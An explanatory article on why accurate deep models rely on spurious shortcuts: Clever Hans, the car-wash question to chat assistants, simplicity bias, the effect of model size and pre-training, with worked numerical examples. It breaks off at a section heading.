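# Why accurate deep models make common-sense mistakes, and how explanations are used to find and correct the cause

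## What is a common-sense mistake in an accurate model?

Most current artificial intelligence uses deep learning. A deep model computes its answers through many layers of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers using examples. The trained model can be right on almost every case in its developers' tests and still make a mistake that hardly any person would. It often does so because it relies on a cue that happened to accompany the right answer in the examples. Researchers in explainable AI, which studies why models give the outputs they do, develop methods to find such cues and use the findings to correct the model.

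The field's standard comparison is Clever Hans, a stallion that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited in Berlin in 1904. Hans seemed to read, calculate and know the calendar, and he tapped out his answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen men looked for tricks and found none. Hans even answered strangers while von Osten was away. The psychologist who solved the case described his tests in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), first published in German in 1907. He showed the horse cards with numbers on them. When the questioner knew the number, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials; when nobody present knew it, he did so in 8% of 49. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner, and in 2 of the 35 in which he certainly could not.

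The cue was a movement of the head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right count, they unknowingly jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20 times. Hans's success with strangers had proved little, because the strangers who got good answers were making the same movement as von Osten.

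A more recent case comes from chat assistants, which run on language models (networks that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it). *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four assistants whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. All four told him to walk, even though the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "hidden constraint" for an unstated fact like this that settles a practical question.

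In both cases, an easily available cue replaced the reasoning that onlookers had assumed. Hans used the head movement, and the assistants apparently used the short distance. The two errors have different origins, though. Hans got bread and carrots for correct answers, and the head movement accompanied the correct answer almost every time, so the correlation he learned from is identifiable. The car-wash error need not come from a correlation in any one labelled dataset. *BrainBench* (2026) suggests that language models learn a general pattern from millions of examples in which a nearby destination makes walking sensible. That pattern is mostly sound. A short distance is a good reason to walk to a coffee shop, and it misleads only when some other fact overrules it.

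"Common sense" here means whatever nearly all people would get right without expertise, so human performance has to be measured, and people do not always meet this standard. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a post on the software company Opper's blog, Wunderlich (2026) reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people chose "drive", far fewer than he had expected. The participants only had to choose between two buttons and had little reason to think, but taken at face value, the figure means that the most famous common-sense failure of 2026 barely meets this definition. Li and colleagues found much higher agreement among trained volunteers on 100 similar scenarios. The volunteers chose the action required by a hidden constraint in 96.5% of ratings when the constraint applied and in 9.8% when it was removed. These figures somewhat overstate human performance, since the same ratings were used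 to decide which scenarios to keep. A fair comparison tests people and models on the same items under similar conditions and does not assume that people score perfectly.

### Training data and test data

Researchers worked out most of the theory on classifiers, which are models that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. To build one that separates waterbirds from landbirds, developers collect photographs, have people label each one, and randomly split the collection into training data and a test set. The training procedure goes through the training data repeatedly, adjusting the model's numbers to bring its outputs closer to the labels. Developers use the test set only at the end. A high score on it shows that the model has done more than memorise the training photographs.

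Test accuracy does not show what the model has learned to recognise. Randomly splitting a collection of images into training and test sets gives both sets the same peculiarities. If nearly all the waterbirds in the collection appear over water, they do so in the test set too, and a model that detects water will score well.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a deliberately simple task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its performance fell to chance, because it had learned the positions. At least three rules would have passed the original test: classifying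 by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. More test pictures from the same source could not have distinguished between these rules, however many were used, and nothing in the training data indicated which rule the researchers intended.

Developers usually set aside a third portion of the same data collection, the validation set, to choose between versions of a model before the final test. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that validation and test sets often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, so a flawed model can look good both when developers select it and when they evaluate it.

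### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

A feature is any property of the input that a model could use. A core feature, like the shape of a bird's bill, is relevant to the right answer both in the training data and outside it. A spurious feature correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no valid connection to it. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) uses a dataset of digits in which most examples of each digit share one colour. The digit itself is the core feature and the colour is spurious. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) describe a text dataset in which a model must decide, among other things, whether two sentences contradict each other. Words such as "never" appear disproportionately in the contradictory pairs, so a model can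 score well by looking for negations.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) points out that which features count as spurious depends on the task. Someone sorting the bird photographs by habitat would need the background, and the bird's own features would become the distraction. The survey also distinguishes two kinds of correlation that a model can exploit. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others are created by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures because of who happened to supply them.

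A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, so it succeeds on ordinary test data but fails when that feature no longer correlates with the correct answer. A model that gets its right answers by a shortcut is called a Clever Hans predictor. For instance, one much-cited image classifier recognised horses by a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture.

The correlation can break when the data a model is used on differ from the data it learned from, a difference called distribution shift. Geirhos and colleagues describe models that recognise cows on grassland but not on a beach. But not every shift does harm. A classifier that relies on grass will still work with a new camera, country and breed of cow as long as the cows are on grass, which is one reason shortcuts can go unnoticed for a long time.

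### A worked example

Suppose a test set holds 5,000 waterbirds and 5,000 landbirds, and the background matches the type of bird in 98% of the photographs of each class. Suppose also that a model ignores the bird and labels a photograph "waterbird" whenever it detects water.

To see what is wrong with this model, researchers divide the photographs into groups by class and by whether they contain the spurious feature. With two classes and two backgrounds, there are four groups.

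| Group | Photographs in the ordinary test | Photographs in a test with equal groups | Accuracy of the background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 4,900 | 2,500 | 100% |
| Landbird on land | 4,900 | 2,500 | 100% |
| Waterbird on land | 100 | 2,500 | 0% |
| Landbird on water | 100 | 2,500 | 0% |

On the ordinary test, the model gets 9,800 of 10,000 photographs right, or 98%. On the test with equal groups, it gets 5,000 right, or 50%, which is no better than chance. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 0%. Its average group accuracy, the mean of the group accuracies with every group weighted equally, is (100 + 100 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 50% on either test.

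Overall accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on each group, weighted by that group's share of the data. For the background rule, this equals the share of photographs in which background and bird agree. If the developers deploy the model in a wetland where agreement falls to 70%, its accuracy also falls to 70%, even though the model hasn't changed.

A second model that uses only the bird and misclassifies 5% of the photographs in every group would score 95% on every measure. Anyone choosing between the two by the ordinary test would pick the first model, even though it does not use the bird.

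This kind of mistake is even harder to measure with a small test set. A set of 200 photographs instead of 10,000 would probably have about four in which the background doesn't match the bird. That is two for each class, which is too few to estimate accuracy.

Real networks seldom rely so completely on one feature. Izmailov and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% for an ordinarily trained network on Waterbirds, a standard research dataset built around this problem of birds and backgrounds. They note that in extreme cases, networks ignore the core features and have zero accuracy on examples where the correlation fails.

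### Four sources of an obvious error

A shortcut is only one of the things that can lie behind a mistake that looks stupid.

An apparent mistake may come from a faulty example. Someone may have labelled a landbird "waterbird", in which case the model's "error" is the correct answer, or the bird may be so small in the picture that people would disagree about it. Written questions have the same problem. Li and colleagues kept 100 of 141 candidate scenarios, requiring, among other conditions, that at least four of five raters agree on the right action. They also found that when a language model grader had the hidden constraint in its instructions, it marked nearly every correct answer wrong in the versions where the constraint no longer applied, so a benchmark with such a grader would count correct answers as failures of common sense.

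Mistakes caused by missing knowledge are different from those caused by misleading cues. If the training photographs include no penguins, a classifier may label penguins as landbirds simply because it lacks the information to classify them correctly.

Finally, a model may have the relevant knowledge and fail to apply it. *BrainBench* interprets the car-wash error this way because the same models can state that a car must be present to be washed. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The study collected replies in which language models recognised that a request was impossible but went along with it anyway. It then put these cases to four models again, either with the impossibility spelled out or as a plain factual question without the original task. All four models answered more than 90% of the cases correctly under each condition, so a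 lack of knowledge is an unlikely cause of those failures. This is much weaker evidence about the replies that never mentioned the problem, because the models may have lacked the knowledge in those cases. The study also selected items that models were likely to get wrong, so its failure rates do not show how often models fail in everyday use.

These sources are not always clearly distinct. Izmailov and colleagues found that networks that rely mainly on a spurious feature often still encode the core feature well in their internal layers. One could fairly say that such a network encodes information about birds that it does not use in its predictions.

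The source of a mistake still matters because different sources need different repairs. A wrong label needs correcting, and a gap in knowledge needs more data. A shortcut calls for a change to the training data or the model itself. If the model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't apply it, rewording the question may be enough. Accuracy can't show which repair is needed, because a mistake from any of the four sources lowers it by the same amount.

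Developers therefore use explanations to tell them apart. Most are post hoc explanations, which are accounts of a trained model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Suppose the model classes a landbird over water as a waterbird. An explanation that traces the output to the water suggests a shortcut. If it traces the output to the bill and feet, the developer should check the label, and then whether the training data contain that species. The same method works on correct answers, where most of a Clever Hans predictor's reliance on shortcuts goes unnoticed. In the example above, 9,800 correct classifications rest on the background. These checks assume that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what the model actually used and not merely what looks plausible to a person.

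## Why does training reward shortcuts?

Developers train nearly all classifiers by empirical risk minimisation, which means adjusting the model's numbers until its average error on the training data is as low as possible. For n training examples with inputs x₁ to xₙ and labels y₁ to yₙ, the procedure looks for the model f that minimises

(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

where the loss is a number that grows as the output gets further from the label.

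This formula uses only the model's outputs and the labels. If the bird and the background predict the label equally well in the training photographs, a model that uses the bird can have the same average loss as one that uses the background.

When the core feature predicts the label less reliably than the shortcut, minimising the average error favours the shortcut. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) trained a network on handwritten digits whose shape agreed with the label 75% of the time and whose colour agreed 85% of the time. The network reached 86.4% accuracy on the training data, but only 14.5% on test data where colour agreed with the label 10% of the time. The optimisation worked as intended, since colour was the better predictor in training.

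The shortcut in the Waterbirds dataset is harder to explain this way. The bird determines the label in every photograph, while the background matches the label in only most of them, so a model that uses the bird can reach the lowest possible average error. Networks still rely on the background, so the explanation must include how training searches for a good model as well as what it minimises.

### A worked example

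The usual search method is gradient descent. It starts from initial weights and repeatedly changes each one in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to how strongly that weight affects the loss.

A simple example is a dataset with two labels, +1 and −1, and two features. The core feature always has the same sign as the label, but its size is only 0.2. The spurious feature always has size 1, and its sign matches the label's in 98% of examples. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and predicts the label from the score's sign. The model is trained with the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−label × score)).

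With both weights at zero, every example has a score of 0 and counts equally. The first step in each weight is then proportional to the average of label times feature:

- core: 0.2
- spurious: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96

The exact step is half of these values times the learning rate, which the developer chooses. With a learning rate of 1, the weights become 0.1 and 0.48 after one step. In every majority example, where both features agree with the label, label times score is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.48 × 1 = 0.50, which is positive, so the prediction is right. In every minority example, it is 0.02 − 0.48 = −0.46, which is negative, so the prediction is wrong.

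This happened because the core feature is smaller, not because it is less reliable. If the core feature also had size 1, its weight after the first step would be 0.5, compared with 0.48 for the shortcut, and the model would classify every example correctly from the start. A small feature has less effect on the score because its weight grows more slowly and each unit of weight adds less.

Further training helps, but slowly. The average loss falls from 0.69 to roughly 0.1 within about 30 steps, almost entirely because of changes to the spurious weight. The majority examples then contribute little loss. The minority examples still push the model towards the core feature, but they make up only 2% of the data and remain misclassified for about 1,800 steps.

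After that, the model comes to rely on the core feature, which separates the two classes perfectly by itself. On separable data, long training of a linear model tends towards the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example, and here that boundary ignores the spurious feature. The example therefore explains why a model picks up a shortcut early, but not why a fully trained network would keep one.

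### Why long training may not remove a shortcut

The example has no irrelevant features, but real images have many. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a similar linear problem with 298 additional features of random noise. The core feature had size 1 and always matched the label, while the spurious feature had size 10 and matched the label 90% of the time. They trained on 1,000 examples and tested on data where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

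After 50,000 passes through the training data, the model had 100% training accuracy and a loss of around one billionth, but less than 40% test accuracy. It had memorised the hundred or so minority examples. Each example has its own random pattern across the 298 noise features, so the model can fit the minority examples by their noise with little effect on its answers for the rest. Combining the large spurious feature with memorised noise takes smaller weights overall than relying on the core feature, and for a linear model, the smallest weights that fit the data also give the largest margin. The memorised noise does not help on new examples, where accuracy was about 90% when the spurious feature matched the label and about 30% when it did not.

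Puli and colleagues prove that this happens when the minority is small enough and the spurious feature and the number of noise features are large enough. Their model had fewer weights than training examples, so the effect does not require an oversized model. They also prove that, in the same setting, a model with an equal margin on every example would use the core feature alone. This is good evidence that the preference for large margins causes the effect, at least in linear models.

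### Simplicity bias

In both linear examples, the spurious feature had an advantage because it was large. Features in a photograph have no size in this sense, but some are much simpler to extract than others. Standard training tends to find models that rely on simple features, a tendency called simplicity bias. Researchers had often cited it as a reason neural networks do well on new data, since a simple rule is less likely to fit the training data by chance.

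In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined simplicity precisely and tested how far the bias toward simple features goes. By their definition, a feature is simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. A "linear" feature needs one piece, because the positive examples lie on one side of a point and the negative examples on the other. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, so the boundary needs four pieces.

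Their main artificial dataset had one linear feature and 49 more complex "5-slab" features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To see which ones a trained network used, they randomised features by replacing each example's value with one from another example. This breaks the feature's connection to the label but leaves its distribution unchanged. They then scored how well the network's outputs still ranked positive examples above negative ones, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Randomising the linear feature reduced the score from 1.0 to 0.5, while randomising all 49 complex features left it at 1.0. The networks had relied only on the linear feature, and they still did when the researchers increased the number of complex features to 249.

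When the researchers removed the linear feature, the same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy with the complex features, so those features were not too hard to learn.

Another version of the test used images that each had a handwritten digit above a photograph. Images in one class showed a 0 and an automobile, and images in the other showed a 1 and a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit. Randomising the photographs did not change their outputs, although one of the networks, GoogLeNet, distinguished automobiles from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

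In those tests, the simple feature predicted the label as well as the others, so a network lost no accuracy on ordinary test data by relying on it. Shah and colleagues then tested a simple feature that was less accurate than the others. They combined a linear feature that could support at most 95% accuracy with 7-slab features that each supported 100%. The networks still relied on the linear feature. They scored 94% to 95% on ordinary test data and about 50% once the researchers randomised that feature, even after a search over learning rate, batch size and two other training settings. Training accuracy was at least 98%, more than the linear feature allows, so the networks had apparently memorised many of the remaining examples, much as the linear model of Puli and colleagues did.

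It is uncertain how much of this applies to ordinary photographs. The researchers built these datasets so that they could measure simplicity, and their wider claim, that real spurious features tend to be the simple ones, is a hypothesis. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues note that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because nobody has a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can be harmful even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, when one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

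### What makes a feature easy to learn

Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to both the data, which make them possible, and the learning procedure, which determines whether a network uses them. Collecting more data does not remove a shortcut if the new examples contain the same correlations. In their account of the learning procedure, the network's architecture, training data, loss and optimisation method together determine what is easy to learn.

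How easy a feature is to learn therefore depends on the network and how it is trained. The network that classified stars and moons by position was fully connected, with separate weights for every place in the picture. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere, could not have taken that shortcut. Many convolutional networks rely on texture instead. They classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant, because texture is enough to tell most objects apart in standard datasets. The loss matters too. Geirhos and colleagues write that cross-entropy, the general form of the logistic loss, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. The worked example behaves this way after its thirtieth step.

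The optimisation method is the least settled of the four. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) model training as a game in which each example is a player that can strengthen either a core part of the network or a shortcut part. They conclude that computing each step from the whole dataset favours shortcuts, while computing it from small random batches favours core features. In their experiments with coloured digits, networks learned colour before the digit, smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour, and random noise in the images increased it. The result about noise fits the linear analysis above. The theorem about batches relies on the strong assumption that the network already contains two separate parts, one for each feature. Small batches are also not enough in general, since Shah and colleagues trained with them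 and still found that networks relied entirely on the simplest feature.

### Why the data cannot settle the matter

Even if developers could remove every bias from the learning procedure, they would still have to specify which feature the model should use, because the training data do not contain that information.

Lin and colleagues show this with an example based on the coloured digits. The data come from two sources in equal amounts, pooled without any record of which example came from where. There are at least two ways such data could have arisen:

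- **Shape is stable.** Shape determines the label, with 25% of labels flipped at random. Colour then follows the label 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other.
- **Colour is stable.** Colour determines the label, with 15% flipped at random. Shape then follows the label 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other.

Both accounts give the same frequencies in the pooled data. Shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of examples, only shape matches in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. No analysis of the pooled examples can therefore distinguish the two accounts, however many examples there are. Lin and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any such dataset whose spurious features carry information about the label.

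Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, uses this argument to explain why correcting shortcuts takes outside information, and gives a short proof for two features. For example, the correct label for a photograph of a landbird over water is "landbird" if the bird determines the label and "waterbird" if the background does. A classifier gives only one answer, so it is right under exactly one of these two rules. The same is true for a waterbird on land. A classifier's accuracies on the mismatched photographs under the two rules must therefore add up to 100%, so under one of them it does no better than chance.

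Puli and colleagues assume that a feature which predicts the label perfectly is the core one. This is often sensible, but a shortcut can also be a perfect predictor, as a photographer's tag would be if it appeared on every horse picture in a collection and on no other picture.

Lin and colleagues also trained networks on both versions of the digits, comparing ordinary training with EIIL and invariant risk minimisation. EIIL estimates the sources using an ordinarily trained model. They gave invariant risk minimisation the true sources, and it searches for features for which the same classifier is best in every source.

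| Method | Knows the sources | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL appears to solve shortcut learning in the first column of results but not in the second. It works when the ordinarily trained model relies on the spurious feature. That model relied on colour in both cases, but colour was spurious only in the first.

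### What breaks the tie

Knowing the sources is enough in this example because the stable feature agrees with the label equally often in both, while the other feature's agreement changes. Records such as the time or place of collection can sometimes be used in place of the sources. Lin and colleagues give two conditions for their method. The record must give no further information about the label once the core features are known, and every spurious feature's relation to the label must vary with the record. They prove that under some further assumptions these conditions are sufficient, and that the method fails without them.

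Their experiments suggest that the quality of the record matters a good deal. One task was to detect smiles in photographs of celebrities, using training data in which smiling was correlated with gender. Worst-case test accuracy was 47.6% with ordinary training. Their method did no better with one extra attribute, such as whether the person looked young, but reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimisation, which was given the gender labels themselves, reached 75.0%.

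People can also supply this information directly. They can label each training photograph by its group, so that a method can give more weight to landbirds over water. Or they can edit a photograph's background and keep its label, to indicate that the background should not matter. Alavi analyses such edits and warns that an automatic check will sometimes accept an edit that has also changed the bird. How well the resulting corrections work is a separate question.

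An explanation can trace an output to the water, but someone who knows what the labels are supposed to mean still has to judge whether the water should matter. The explanation is useful because that person might never have thought to label the photographs by background.

### Competing definitions of a shortcut

Researchers agree on the standard examples of shortcuts but disagree about what makes them shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues count something as a shortcut only if it fails on data from outside the original source. This test is easy to apply, but the result depends on which other data the tester tries. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* says a model takes a shortcut whenever it bases its decision on a feature that people have judged irrelevant to the task, even if it never fails. A classifier that recognises cows by grass, and is used only where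 every cow stands on grass, takes a shortcut by the survey's definition but not yet by Geirhos and colleagues', because it hasn't failed. The survey also rejects an earlier definition that counts only unpredictive features as spurious, because a spurious feature can correlate perfectly with the label.

Causal definitions are meant to remove the element of choice. Lin and colleagues count the direct causes of the label as the stable features, because these causes keep the same relation to the label when other variables are changed. This definition fits photographs poorly, because a duck's bill is a result of its being a duck, not a cause. The definition works better if "label" means the annotator's decision, which the visible bill helps to cause.

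A fourth approach, which Li, Gai and Zhang list alongside the behavioural and causal ones, defines shortcuts as features that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the input can overturn. This definition covers some shortcuts but misses others, such as a lake in the background, which is not an especially fragile pattern.

Their own definition compares two features in a given model. For birds and backgrounds, it uses pairs of photographs with the same type of bird on different backgrounds, and pairs with different types on the same background. The score for each kind of pair is how often the model gives both photographs the same answer, minus how often both have the same label. A model that uses only the background scores 0 − 1 = −1 on the first kind and 1 − 0 = 1 on the second. The shortcut bias is half the difference, (1 − (−1)) / 2 = 1, which is the maximum. A model that always classifies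 by the bird scores 0 on both, so its bias is 0.

This is a clear and practical measure of reliance on two named features, but as a general definition it is both too strict and too loose. It is too strict because a core feature has to match the label on every possible input, which rules out the coloured digits, where even the stable feature is sometimes wrong. It is too loose because, when a core feature exists, any model with accuracy strictly between 0% and 100% has some shortcut relative to it, as Li, Gai and Zhang prove. In most cases, the model's own output would qualify as the shortcut. A classifier that mislabels penguins only because none appeared in its training data would then count as taking a shortcut, although that data may contain no misleading cue to find or remove.

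## Do larger and more complex models make more of these mistakes?

People who blame complexity for common-sense mistakes may mean either that complex models rely on shortcuts more than simple models do, or that people have more trouble noticing when a complex model relies on one. Neither claim implies the other, because a simple model can rely on a shortcut that people can easily see, and a complex model can use the core feature in a way that nobody understands.

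Complexity here mostly means the number of adjustable weights. Developers can add weights by making a network deeper (more layers) or wider (more units in each layer). An overparameterised model has far more weights than it needs to fit every training example without error.

### When extra size hurts

The best-known evidence for the first claim comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They used Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task was to classify each person as blonde or not, and few of the blonde people were men. For CelebA, they trained a network at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed the photographs through a fixed network and trained a simple classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of that network's outputs.

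They used reweighting instead of ordinary training. This method divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data, so that the four groups count equally. It requires someone to label the groups first.

| Task | Best small model, worst-group training error | Best small model, worst-group test error | Large models with no training error, worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
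| CelebA | 12.4% | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 17.7% | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell on both tasks as the models got larger. The large models correctly classified every blonde man and every waterbird on land in the training data but did badly on new examples from those groups, which suggests that they had memorised the training examples.

With ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every model size, at over 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. Reweighting helped the smaller models but not the large ones. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites this work as evidence that overparameterised models are more susceptible to shortcuts in general, but the experiments support that only for models trained with reweighting. A developer who has no group labels, and so can't reweight, would have done no worse on these two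 tasks with the larger model.

Sagawa and colleagues then looked for the conditions that produce the effect, using 3,000 artificial examples. The spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of them, and the core feature was much noisier than the spurious one. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers made the groups equal in size, the effect reversed and large models did better than all the small ones. Large models also did better when the spurious feature was noisier than the core feature, or when it carried no information.

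### The price of memorising exceptions

In Puli and colleagues' linear experiment, relying on a shortcut and memorised noise required smaller weights than relying on the core feature. A small calculation shows when this happens. Suppose a core feature has size 0.2 and always agrees with the label, while a spurious feature has size 1 and usually agrees with it. The label times the model's score must be at least 1 on every training example, and solutions are compared by the sum of their squared weights.

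- **Using the core feature alone.** The weight has to be 1 / 0.2 = 5, which costs 25.
- **Using the spurious feature and memorising the exceptions.** A spurious weight of 1 costs 1 and gives every ordinary example a score of 1. Each exception gets −1, so the model has to make up a difference of 2 from that example's random noise. If the noise has a squared norm of 10 (its squared values add up to 10) and doesn't overlap with the noise in other examples, adding 0.2 times the noise pattern to the weights is enough, since 0.2 × 10 = 2. This costs 0.2² × 10 = 0.4. With n exceptions, the total is 1 + 0.4n.

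With 8 exceptions, the second solution has a penalty of 4.2, far below the first solution's 25. With 100 exceptions, its penalty is 41. Training that favours small weights therefore produces a model that uses the shortcut when there are 8 exceptions and the core feature when there are 100. The two penalties are equal at 60 exceptions.

The true optimum may mix the two. Among models that memorise only the exceptions, the one with the lowest objective value for 8 exceptions has a core weight of about 0.72, a spurious weight of about 0.86 and an objective value of 3.6. It misclassifies new exceptions, whose noise was not in its training data. For 100 exceptions, the weights are about 3.1 and 0.38, the objective value is 15.5, and the model classifies new exceptions correctly. The switch from misclassifying new exceptions to classifying them correctly also happens at 60 exceptions.

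Size matters because a model needs spare parameters to memorise each exception separately. If it has too few, and reweighting increases the penalty for errors on the exceptions, its only good option is to rely on the core feature.

In Sagawa and colleagues' own analysis, the core feature is noisy instead of small. A model that uses it gets a fixed share of all the training examples wrong and has to memorise those, whereas a model that uses a clean spurious feature has to memorise only the minority. They prove that the squared norm of the solution using the core feature grows with the size of the whole dataset, while that of the solution using the spurious feature need grow only with the size of the minority. Their theorem covers an extreme case, in which the majority makes up at least 99.95% of the data and the noise levels meet certain conditions. A large enough linear model then has a worst-group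 error of at least two thirds. They caution that real spurious features need not be less noisy than core features. A core feature might be accurate but complex, which their proof doesn't cover.

The same analysis explains why reweighting stops working. When a linear model can fit every example, long training leads to the largest-margin boundary, which deleting examples can move but reweighting can't. Sagawa and colleagues cut the larger groups in CelebA down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. On the reduced data, increasing model size lowered both errors. A strong penalty on large weights also lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models, but it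 raised their average error.

### Pre-training changes the picture

Most developers now start with a pre-trained network, one already trained on a large general dataset, rather than with random weights. They then train it further on their own task, which is called fine-tuning.

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of several image and language networks under ordinary training. Larger models were never clearly worse on the worst group. Size made little difference for networks trained from scratch. Larger pre-trained networks did better on Waterbirds and the sentence-pair dataset MultiNLI, but not on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error of a pre-trained 152-layer network was about 18% lower than that of an 18-layer one. The researchers advise using larger pre-trained models when group labels are unavailable.

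Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and pairs that share most of their words usually have the label "follows". HANS is a test set built to break this correlation. For example, it pairs "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" with "The manager saw the tourists", which does not follow. PAWS does the same for paraphrase detection, using pairs of questions with the same words in a different order.

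| Model | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | PAWS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, not pre-trained | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

The large version of BERT has about three times as many weights as the base version, and RoBERTa was pre-trained on ten times as much text as BERT. More weights and more text both raised accuracy on HANS, but neither raised it much on PAWS.

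The gains on HANS depended on a few counterexamples in the training data. Of MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs, 727 resemble the difficult HANS cases. When Tu and colleagues removed pairs of this kind, starting with those that shared the most words, accuracy on HANS fell for every model. With 6.4% removed, most pre-trained models were near chance, no better than models without pre-training. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause a similar drop. So pre-training had made the models better at learning from exceptions, rather than teaching them to ignore word overlap.

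Models seem to need more exceptions to do well on PAWS than its training data supplied. When Tu and colleagues trained directly on 11,990 examples of each kind, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS.

This fits the calculation above if pre-training makes the core feature easier to use. Raising the feature's size from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the penalty for relying on it from 25 to 4, so the shortcut stops being the lower-penalty solution at 8 exceptions instead of just over 60. This is only an interpretation, but it would explain why one network merely memorises exceptions that lead another to learn the right rule.

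Izmailov and colleagues also found large gains on Waterbirds. With ordinary fine-tuning, a large modern network, ConvNext, reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%, compared with 68.8% for the older standard network. However, much of this gain may come from the pre-training data, which has many of the same birds among its classes, so the network had already learned to recognise them. When they took a ConvNext that had never been trained on the Waterbirds training set and fitted only its last layer to a small set of photographs with groups of equal size, it reached 94.0%. Training the whole network on Waterbirds before fitting the last layer raised this only to 94.3%. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be a main measure of how well large pre-trained models learn features. On satellite images and chest X-rays, which look little like the pre-training photographs, training on the task itself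 helped more.

Studies of newer language models have found no steady benefit from size. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights on data with deliberate spurious correlations. In one instruction-following task at the stronger correlation setting (90%), whether the largest model beat the smallest depended on the training method. The largest scored 31.4% and the smallest 33.8% when they learned by imitating example answers, but the largest scored 38.2% and the smallest 35.8% when they learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

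*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined three Tülu 3 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, fine-tuned on the same examples. All three had picked up accidental habits from those examples, such as giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian, or using a particular format for a maths solution when the question included a character's backstory. The smallest model showed these habits most consistently, but they were significant at every size.

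### Are larger language models less reliable?

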